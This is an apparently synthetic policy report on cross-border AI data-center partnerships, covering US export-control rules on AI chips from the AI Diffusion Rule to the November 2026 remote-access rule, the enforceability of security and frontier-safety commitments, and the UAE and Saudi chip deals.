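# Cross-border compute partnerships and the enforceability of safety commitments

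## What a cross-border compute partnership is and what makes a promise enforceable

A cross-border compute partnership is an AI data center whose owners, host country, operator and main users fall under the laws of more than one state. Usually an American company supplies the processors and the host country supplies the land and electricity, while the money may come from either or from elsewhere. Training and running the largest AI models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which some countries can power and house faster than others. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists abundant energy and rapid construction among what attracts American AI companies to the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

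The United States controls the export of these chips, mainly to keep their computing power from China, so the partners promise to keep the chips on site and to stop barred customers from using them. Some also promise to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities. Such a promise may bind a company in one country, concern a data center in a second and matter most to the government of a third.

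### The roles in one data center

A single site can involve eight parties, counting the two governments.

| Role | What the party does | Law that binds it first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Designs and sells the processors | Supplier state | Nvidia, United States |
| Chip owner | Holds title to the servers | The owner's home state | A Gulf investment fund |
| Landowner and power supplier | Provides site, building and electricity | Host state | A UAE developer |
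| Operator | Runs the machines, controls accounts and logs | The operator's home state and the host state | Microsoft in the UAE |
| Tenant | Rents the computing power | The tenant's home state | An AI developer in France |
| End user | Has its work done on the chips | Wherever it is | The developer's client in India |
| Host state | Issues permits, can send inspectors or police | Its own | UAE |
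| Supplier state | Licenses the chips | Its own | United States |

One company can fill several rows or share a row with others. Microsoft gets its UAE data centers mainly from a developer called Khazna. When CSIS described the arrangement in early 2025, the Emirati AI company G42 owned 60% of Khazna, and the state-owned telecoms company e& owned the other 40%. G42 had by then publicly cut its ties with Chinese technology firms. But e& still had an agreement with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei on energy-saving work across its infrastructure, including data centers, and CSIS could not tell whether that work might involve sites that American companies run. Stargate UAE, which G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, divides the roles differently.

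The division matters because different parties hold the knowledge and the power. The operator can see who logs in, the owner can sell the servers, and only the host state can force entry to the site. The supplier state can refuse the next shipment, but it may have nobody near the hardware it has already sent.

### Two kinds of promise

Security terms are promises about where the chips and the model weights are and who may use them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Partners tend to keep their contracts private, so the clearest examples come from published rules. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules.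 One condition is that the customer screens its own users rigorously enough to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips over a network. Another is that the exporter hands over a list of remote users who are in, or have their ultimate parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule doesn't cover Gulf campuses, but the promises are of the same type.

Frontier safety commitments are promises by AI developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to limit or halt them above stated thresholds. Sixteen companies signed a set of these at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and not to develop or deploy it at all if they could not keep those risks below thresholds they would set themselves. G42 was one of the signers, so it has made both kinds of promise.

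Security terms and safety commitments differ in who receives them and in what would count as breaking them, though press releases call both "safety" or "security." An export license often depends on security terms, which gives the US government a direct interest in them and a legal basis for enforcing them. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and no license depends on them. Whether a rack of chips is still in Abu Dhabi is a matter of fact, but deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes judgment, and the company whose product is at stake makes that judgment first. Promises to guard model weights don't fit neatly into either category. BIS put the weights of some advanced models on its control list in January 2025 but removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so these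 promises can no longer rest mainly on that list.

### How US export law applies to a chip abroad

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A license is permission for a particular transaction, and the exporter has to apply for it. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations, which any exporter may use without applying if the transaction meets the conditions.

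BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group A:5 is the most favored, and Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of two restrictive groups and into A:5, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as generally reserved for close allies and partners. The move made several license exceptions available, but BIS kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips unless the end user is on a list of approved recipients. As of August that list included UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and certain American AI companies with their UAE subsidiaries, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026). Other Emirati companies must apply for a license to receive these chips.

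A country's law normally stops at its border, but BIS's jurisdiction attaches to the item. *Part 734* of its regulations, which defines their scope, covers all items of US origin "wherever located". The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips outside the United States, so they come under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rules. These rules cover a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the plant that made it is such a product. The version for advanced computing chips applies to every destination, and BIS kept that scope in its November 2026 rule. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need American permission even if it never enters the United States.

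Three kinds of movement count:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. The servers need not move at all.

If an Emirati company buys servers under a license and sells them to a Saudi company, that is a reexport. If it sells them to a neighbor in Abu Dhabi, that is an in-country transfer. But if it keeps the servers and rents time on them to a customer in Shanghai, no hardware moves or changes hands, and the definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer fit badly. CSIS similarly warns that computing power can be diverted while the hardware stays secure. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using remote computing through data centers in third countries to circumvent the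 restrictions on shipment. Under the rule, an exporter needs a license for chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is from one of these places, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The rule also covers a later change of use, even if whoever then holds the chips was not a party to the original sale.

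In the regulations, "knows" covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS may infer knowledge from a person's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A seller who declines to ask an obvious question is therefore not protected by ignorance of the answer. But a seller who asked sensible questions and was convincingly lied to may have broken no rule. The liability then lies with the liar, who may well be in another country.

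The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy, and selling them covered items requires a license. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended that change in November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, the restrictions do not automatically cover an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, so checking a customer's name against the list may not reveal that a listed company owns it.

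### Total processing performance

Export rules need a number for how powerful a chip is, and BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each operation is one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers usually quote TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, which already counts both, so TPP is TFLOPS times bit length, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

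One example is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists the liquid-cooled version of its successor at 2,500 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 153% more than the H100. The H100 therefore performs at 2,500 ÷ 2.53, or about 988 TFLOPS, and its TPP is 988 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The result is about the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

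In eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the control list's main entry for AI chips covers those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance is high enough relative to their area. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the higher threshold. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the H100 exceeds the thresholds almost tenfold, which matches the 1,600 threshold but not the 4,800 one.

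TPP leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a trained model can answer users. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, and so essentially the same TPP, but it has more and faster memory. BIS evidently noticed this gap, because its January 2026 rule on sales to China, which makes the H200 eligible for case-by-case review, limits memory bandwidth in addition to capping TPP at 21,000.

The TPP of a shipment or data center is the sum of the TPP of its chips, according to the licensing instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile. The 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly raised money to buy in late 2024 total about 1.6 billion TPP. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

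### Four conditions for enforceability

A promise in one of these partnerships is enforceable if four things are true of it:

1. It states a duty clearly enough that an outsider could tell whether someone had broken it.
2. Somebody has a way to detect a breach.
3. Somebody has the authority to act on what they detect.
4. The sanction costs the breaker more than the breach gains it.

Vague duties make a promise hard to enforce even when the other conditions are met. G42 told CSIS that it had sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies, and its investment arm told the Financial Times the same. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle overseen by the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42. That transfer would satisfy a promise that G42 itself would not own the shares, but apparently not a promise that the people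 behind G42 would have no stake in Chinese technology firms.

How easily a violation can be detected depends a great deal on what was promised. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed from G42's facilities. That is decent evidence, but it comes from a business partner with $1.5 billion invested in G42, not from an inspector. CSIS's own delegation toured a data center and found nothing to contradict the claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards. A tour is a weak test because it can show fences and cameras but not who is logged in or from where.

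Of the things that make a promise enforceable, authority suffers most when a partnership crosses a border. US law empowers BIS to investigate abroad, demand information and check shipments before and after they leave. But BIS also commits its officials to follow the host country's laws "to the extent possible", so in practice an inspection needs the host state's cooperation or at least its tolerance. BIS states in the same part of the regulations that complying with one country's rules doesn't excuse anyone from the other's. An operator could therefore face a US demand for customer records that local law forbids it to hand over.

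The fourth condition has some arithmetic in it. Let G be what the breaker gains and S what the sanction costs it. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects the breach and *a* the chance that someone then acts. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if

*d* × *a* × S > G

With a 50% chance of detection and a 40% chance of action, *d* × *a* is 0.2, so the sanction has to be worth more than five times the gain. Fines may be too small for that. Losing access to future chips might be enough, at least for a company that wants many more of them. G42, for example, told CSIS's delegation that it hoped to build 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement. The threat weakens once the company has finished building or can get chips from another supplier. It also weakens if American companies would lose so much business that Washington hesitates to act, which lowers *a*.

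One way around that hesitation is to give the permission an expiry date. The approval that lets G42 and Core42 receive advanced chips without a license expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or obtain further approval, so BIS can withhold chips after that date without having to prove a breach. The expiry doesn't affect machines already installed. BIS has a narrower tool for those, which applies to the software keys that renew a customer's right to use hardware. If a license requirement arises after the sale, for instance because the customer was added to the Entity List, each later key also needs a license. The effect depends on whether the machines need new keys to keep running.

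## US licensing of AI chip exports, from the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

BIS can block chip exports only to buyers who need a license, and the rules on who needs one have changed several times since January 2025. That month, the outgoing Biden administration extended the license requirement to the whole world, with exceptions for allies and small buyers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this requirement. It drafted its own worldwide requirement in early 2026, but withdrew the draft about a week after reporters obtained it. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring licenses for a much shorter list of countries. Most of the partnerships in the Gulf and Southeast Asia formed while these rules were changing.

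### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule is the common name for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it aimed to limit what adversaries could get and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The rule sorted countries into tiers.

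Tier 1 was 18 allies, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, which could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. Tier 3 was the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, which could not buy them at all. Tier 2 was everyone else, including the countries where the large cross-border campuses were being built (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia), but also Poland and Portugal, which are NATO members.

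A buyer in a Tier 2 country had several routes to American chips:

| Route | How much | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s | No license |
| Ordinary license | A share of the country's cap of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s | A license, while the cap had room |
| Approved operator | Above the country cap | Security standards and regular reports to BIS |
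| Agreement between governments | A higher cap for the country | An understanding between the host state and the United States |

The chip counts come from dividing each TPP figure by the TPP of one H100, roughly 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

The cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), so it allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. The H100's liquid-cooled successor has a TPP of 40,000, and the cap of 790 million TPP allowed only 19,750 of them. The 100,000 H100s that xAI wanted in late 2024 were twice what the rule allowed a Tier 2 country under ordinary licenses. The cap would hardly have affected a university or a bank, but a developer planning a campus to train frontier models would have had to become an approved operator, rent from one, or get its government to negotiate with the United States.

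The cap's main function was therefore to push large projects toward the routes with conditions. After the rule ended, its supporters most wanted to save the security standards for approved operators, which are the closest the United States has come to writing security terms for foreign data centers into general law.

Approved operators from Tier 1, which comprised the United States and allied countries, also had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1. A company that wanted to put 100,000 chips in Tier 2 countries therefore needed at least 300,000 in Tier 1.

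The rule also put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time. It covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which BIS used as a rough proxy for capability. Nobody could send these weights to Tier 3. In Tier 2, only companies from Tier 1 countries could store them, and only in data centers that met standards for cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and independence from risky suppliers. Models whose weights the developer had already published were exempt, since anyone could download them.

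### A rule that BIS would not enforce

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for a few provisions. On May 13, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement.

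Jenner & Block listed three possible replacements for the AI Diffusion Rule: a stricter worldwide license requirement without tiers, controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other smuggling routes, and a series of bilateral negotiations. The administration eventually tried all three, and negotiated with the Gulf states first.

An agency has to publish a new rule to repeal a regulation, and a press release isn't enough. BIS took eighteen months to publish one, and until then the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. That mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to strike it down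 by a fast procedure.

GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12, 2026. It found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry out the rescission planned in the press release, so Congress had nothing to review yet. Commerce argued that the order to stop enforcing, also in the press release, merely told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO concluded that the order was a rule, which Commerce had never submitted, because it covered every regulated company, had no end date or comment process, and suspended licensing and reporting duties that the law still imposed.

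GAO did not find that BIS had to resume enforcement, and BIS did not resume it. But the decision made exporters' legal position more uncomfortable. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. A company that relied on the press release and shipped chips without a license in 2025 could in principle face a case from a less forgiving administration in 2029. Pillsbury thought such a company would have a decent argument that it had relied on the government's word, but advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

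The inequality in the previous section, *d* × *a* × *S* > *G*, describes this episode rather well. The announcement cut *a*, the chance that BIS would act on a breach, to roughly zero, and no fine is large enough to make up for that. The chance stayed above zero only because BIS could still act within the five-year limit.

Setting the rule aside also left doubt about controls that BIS had never meant to drop. The AI Diffusion Rule had restated some older guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity after May 2025 about whether those parts still held, including whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Singapore needed a license. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it did, and that companies could keep running chips they had already bought. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, read this as a sign that American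 firms had been selling to such subsidiaries illicitly (FDD 2026). Such sales probably did take place, since the guidance provided for chips already bought. It is less clear that they were illicit, because that depends on whether a license was already required, which is the question the guidance was issued to settle.

It was also unclear how the attempted rescission affected chip factories. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires a factory that makes advanced logic chips to presume that they are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, so that a Chinese firm can't order them through a harmless-looking design company. In July 2026, a year after BIS had said it was simplifying the rules, Warren, a Democrat, wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the attempted rescission had opened a loophole in this rule that still existed. John Moolenaar, the Republican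 who chairs the House committee on China, also asked BIS to make clear that the rule remained in effect, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

### The draft of March 2026

The promised replacement surfaced on March 5, 2026, when Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft that they had seen. Bloomberg published its own account at about the same time. Under the draft, companies would have needed American permission for nearly every export of AI chips to any country, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported. The Biden rule had let close allies off, and this one did not. Scrutiny would instead have grown with the size of the purchase:

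- Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a fairly simple review. The smallest installations could avoid a license altogether if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that kept them from being linked into a cluster.
- Above 1,000, clearance in advance, possibly with conditions such as disclosing the buyer's business model or letting US officials visit.
- Above 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country, the involvement of the host government. Washington would approve these only for allies that made strict security commitments and also invested in American AI. The draft gave no ratio for the investment.

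This outline mostly follows Bloomberg's version, as summarized by Capital Brief. Reuters described governments becoming involved at much smaller purchase sizes, with formal assurances from the buyer's government for purchases of up to 100,000 chips and official visits for up to 200,000. It isn't clear whether the reporters saw different drafts or interpreted the same unfinished draft differently.

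The 2026 draft's top threshold of 200,000 chips comes to 8 billion TPP if each chip counts for 40,000 TPP, the figure for the first chips of that generation. That is ten times the cap that the AI Diffusion Rule put on a whole Tier 2 country. But the draft was also stricter for small buyers. An order of 1,700 H100s needed no license in 2025, while under the draft even an order of fewer than 1,000 chips could need one.

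Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration and is now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the rule could help against smuggling to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he found the license requirements far too broad, and said that applying them to everyone, including allies, raised the concern that the administration wanted them more as a bargaining chip than as a safeguard. The Commerce Department lent some support to this concern when it said that it was discussing how to formalize the approach of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

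On March 13 the White House budget office, which reviews regulations before publication, posted a notice that Commerce had withdrawn the draft rule, with no reason given, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. A former official quoted by Republic World (2026) attributed the withdrawal to disagreement inside the administration over how to stay ahead in AI while protecting national security.

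Three days later the Commerce Department invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) described the two policies as a pair, one tightening review of advanced chips and the other promoting American technology, infrastructure and security standards. When they published, only the promotional policy was in operation.

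Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that the bureau was pursuing its mission "more strongly than ever", according to his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Lawyers in Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* read the hearing as the "confirmed death" of the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that Kessler had invited Congress to judge BIS by its enforcement. Within days, Warren complained in a Senate Banking Committee statement that Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement.

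Model weights had dropped out of the discussion by then. The March draft did not mention them, and the 2025 control existed only on paper. But *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress about temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler justified them on national security grounds and called them a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. Developers could tell in advance which weights the old control covered, but they can learn much less from restrictions on two named models, at least until the standards exist.

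### Five countries and an exclusion for American buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the attention went to the new rule's control on renting computing power to Chinese companies, but it also changed where American chips can go without a license.

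The rule removed the worldwide license requirement, most of the license exceptions that came with it and the control on model weights. It restored the older requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS uses for national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are in none of those groups, because BIS says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

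The starting point is therefore the reverse of what it was in January 2025. Then a country needed a place among 18 allies to buy freely, and Poland didn't have one. Now a country can buy freely unless it is on a list, and Poland is not on it. (The UAE, with its list of approved recipients, is a case of its own.)

A buyer doesn't need a license for the five countries if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in the United States, provided that someone files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

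Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian company each order 5,000 of the same servers for neighboring sites in southern Malaysia. The American company's order can ship immediately as long as the required reports follow. The Malaysian company has to wait for a license, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions. The location, the chips and the risk of a break-in are the same, but Washington has more power over the American company. Its parent has executives, bank accounts and other business within reach of US courts, so there is less need to settle everything before the chips leave. For the Malaysian company, the license may be the only point at which BIS has much leverage.

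That seems a sensible way to reduce licensing, but it depends on the reports being informative. Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the reports. That could be the American cloud company moving its own equipment, or a server maker that has never visited the data center. A server maker knows what it sold and to whom, but may not know a year later whether the racks are still there. Knowing that a buyer has its headquarters in the United States also doesn't reveal who rents the machines, so the rule needs its separate control on remote access.

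The rule's authorship is also unusual. In its press release, BIS attributed the drafting and direction of the work to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still has to process the licenses and read the monthly reports, and it is unclear how willingly it will do so.

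The rule already binds exporters because it is an interim final rule. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

### What each side thinks exports should buy

People who wanted to keep the AI Diffusion Rule, or at least its security standards, were relying on something like this argument:

1. Foreign buyers want American chips badly enough, and have few enough alternatives, that they will accept conditions to get them.
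2. The conditions make the chips and the models on them more secure than they would otherwise be.
3. Washington will really withhold chips from a buyer who refuses the conditions or breaks them.
4. So the United States should ration chips and hand out the larger amounts in return for security terms.

The events of 2025 and 2026 bear on these premises quite unevenly.

Buyers will evidently accept conditions beyond the purchase price to get access to advanced chips. According to Reuters, the US administration required Saudi Arabia to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy them, even though no caps were in force. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also agreed to invest in the United States.

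Khan's worry also applies here, because a buyer will make only so many concessions. If an American negotiator asks for a large investment in American data centers, the buyer may be less willing to accept inspectors or customer logs. The AI Diffusion Rule called for security and reporting from Tier 2 operators. The March draft called for security and matching investment from the largest buyers, and the Commerce Department's own description of the Gulf deals stressed the investment. Having billions of dollars in American data centers could give foreign investors more to lose by cheating, but only if Washington were prepared to put that investment at risk over a breach, which seems less likely the more money is involved.

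There is little evidence on the second premise, because the AI Diffusion Rule's security standards never applied to anyone. The bipartisan group of senators who tried to save the standards in July 2025 wrote of "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers" in a letter quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). That phrase describes what the standards were for, and there are no results to compare it with.

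The third premise has held up worst. BIS dropped the caps two days before companies had to comply, and a second worldwide rule disappeared eight days after the first press reports. In between, in January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for certain chips going to China itself with case-by-case review. Each decision might be defensible, but together they would lead a reasonable foreign buyer to expect American terms to soften if it waits. The five-country requirement is evidence against that expectation, but as of early December 2026 it is only weeks old.

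#### Whether buyers would turn to China

In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would drive countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or toward building their own technology. In July Alford (2025), a Republican member of the House, wrote to the Secretary that the rule would have helped China win the AI race. If these critics are right, the caps add no security, because the chips end up in data centers where the United States has no say.

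This argument against caps works only if Chinese companies have enough good chips to sell abroad and buyers prefer those chips to American ones with conditions. The first is doubtful for 2025 and 2026. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that the price of banned Nvidia chips on China's black market had doubled. The price may have risen only because smuggling had become harder, but buyers in China were still paying it, which suggests that Chinese chips were not meeting demand even at home and that China was poorly placed to export them in bulk.

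Although the Trump administration disliked the caps, it also tried directly to keep operators from switching to Chinese chips. When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips could bring substantial criminal and administrative penalties. A Malaysian or Emirati operator considering a switch would also have had to weigh that risk.

The critics' better reply is that one year's black-market prices are a poor test, because caps would do their damage only once buyers had good alternatives. Chinese production will probably grow, and Chinese suppliers would want to find customers whose US supply was rationed. This may be right, but it is also a reason to be careful about what the Gulf deals prove. Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted conditions in return for very large quantities of chips, which doesn't show how buyers would respond to a cap of 50,000 H100s,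 the situation the senators were describing. Supporters would answer that no serious buyer was ever stuck at 50,000, since security standards and government agreements offered ways past the cap, though nobody found out how quickly BIS would have approved anyone.

#### The burden on allies

The complaint about allies was partly about where the rule drew the line between countries. The rule barely affected eighteen countries, but it put others that consider themselves close to the United States in the same tier as countries the US government distrusts. Morrison Foerster recalls protests from partners and allies as well as from industry. Supporters replied that the line had to fall somewhere, that small orders were exempt, and that a government could negotiate a higher cap.

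The March 2026 draft had no line between favored countries and the rest, yet it would have burdened allies more than the Biden rule did, so the line was at most part of the problem. France and Japan could buy freely under the Biden rule, but the draft would have made their companies ask for permission. The November rule spares them but adds Thailand, a US treaty ally, and Singapore, a close security partner. Every version has therefore burdened some friendly country. The justification changed in November to a specific claim about the risk of diversion in five places. A government can dispute that claim, or fix the problem and ask to come off the list. Portugal could do less about its exclusion from the Biden rule's 18 favored countries.

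Alford had also asked for a quick replacement, so that companies would have a stable environment. The replacement took another sixteen months, and for most of that time exporters were unsure whether to obey a regulation that the regulator had told its own staff to ignore. This uncertainty may have been a bigger problem than the caps for a company signing a ten-year lease on a data center.

#### Whether exported chips slow construction at home

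The opposite objection is that the United States has been too generous with its chips. The senators who wanted to keep the security standards warned that companies were "eager" to move much of their AI infrastructure abroad, where governments were offering subsidies and preferential treatment. If Nvidia's annual output is limited, sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for Texas.

Whether exporting a chip is a real loss to the United States depends on why companies build abroad. If American sites lack electricity, the chip would have sat unused, and the United States loses little by sending it to a country with spare power. CSIS's account supports that reading, since it attributes the UAE's appeal to energy and fast construction. If companies go abroad mainly for the subsidies, they could have built at home, and the senators have a point. Each explanation probably fits some projects, but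 no public figures show how many.

Under the 75 percent rule, regulators did not need to know why a company was building abroad. It could seek subsidies or power anywhere, as long as three quarters of its computing power stayed in the United States or allied countries. The Gulf deals and the March draft replaced that ratio with investment, which is a weaker substitute because it can pay for a new power plant in a few years but does nothing about the chips that leave in the meantime.

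The destination part of the November rule has neither a ratio nor an investment requirement. Its exclusion also makes building in the five countries easier for American companies than for their local competitors, and American companies are the ones the senators expected to leave.

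## The Gulf deals

While the worldwide rules were changing, the UAE and Saudi Arabia obtained American chips through their own agreements with Washington. Each country works mainly through one state-backed company. The UAE uses G42, and Saudi Arabia uses Humain, which its Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. The partners freely announce megawatts and dollar figures but publish much less about security. The best public evidence of what Washington expects from them is a rule BIS issued in July 2026.

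### The UAE campus

The UAE deal dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, and a framework between the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42 was to lead a consortium with American partners.

A data center's power capacity gives a rough estimate of how many chips it can run. Humain expects a planned 84-megawatt expansion to hold about 27,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3.1 kilowatts per processor, so 5 gigawatts would run some 1.6 million. Newer chips tend to draw more power, so the real number would probably be lower.

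The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. Dubai Eye's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* lists Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as the other partners. Nvidia makes the processors, Cisco makes network equipment, and OpenAI and Oracle are to run the site. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is OpenAI and Oracle's partner in the original Stargate venture, which builds data centers in the United States.

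These descriptions don't specify who will own the servers. If an American company owns them, it can import them under its own permission and answer for them in American courts. If G42 owns them, they must be imported under G42's permission, which has an expiry date.

The host state may also acquire a stake in the main tenant, OpenAI. In November, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI had signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds from the region were reportedly discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI will be among the parties best placed to notice a problem at the site and report it to Washington, which would be more awkward if the host state were a shareholder.

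#### The chip quota and what the UAE gave for it

Only press reports give the number of chips the campus may import. In May 2025, they described a quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* repeats the total. At 40,000 TPP per chip, the quota is 20 billion TPP a year, about 25 times the cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have put on the UAE's ordinary licenses. G42's 100,000 chips alone would be five times the cap.

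Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee gave a much lower estimate of the UAE's gain from the end of that rule, saying it would get three or four times as many chips as it otherwise would have. Both multiples could be right, since the old rule let approved operators exceed the cap.

How the chips are divided matters more for enforcement than how many there are. Under the reported terms, American companies would own four-fifths of them, and Washington can punish those companies at home. It has fewer ways to punish G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

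In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The investment is supposed to match what the partners build in Abu Dhabi, which an outsider could check once the partners publish what they have spent. The promise about China is harder to check without a definition of "AI ties". It isn't clear, for example, whether Huawei's energy-saving work in an Emirati data center would count.

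### From approval to first deliveries

The Commerce Department approved chips for American companies in the UAE first, then on November 19, 2025, authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) says that the limit applies to computing power, so the companies could presumably buy a different mix of chips within it. At 40,000 TPP per chip, each approval comes to 1.4 billion TPP, almost twice the old cap for a whole country.

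The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* contains only one published condition, that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that some details were still open when the department announced the approvals.

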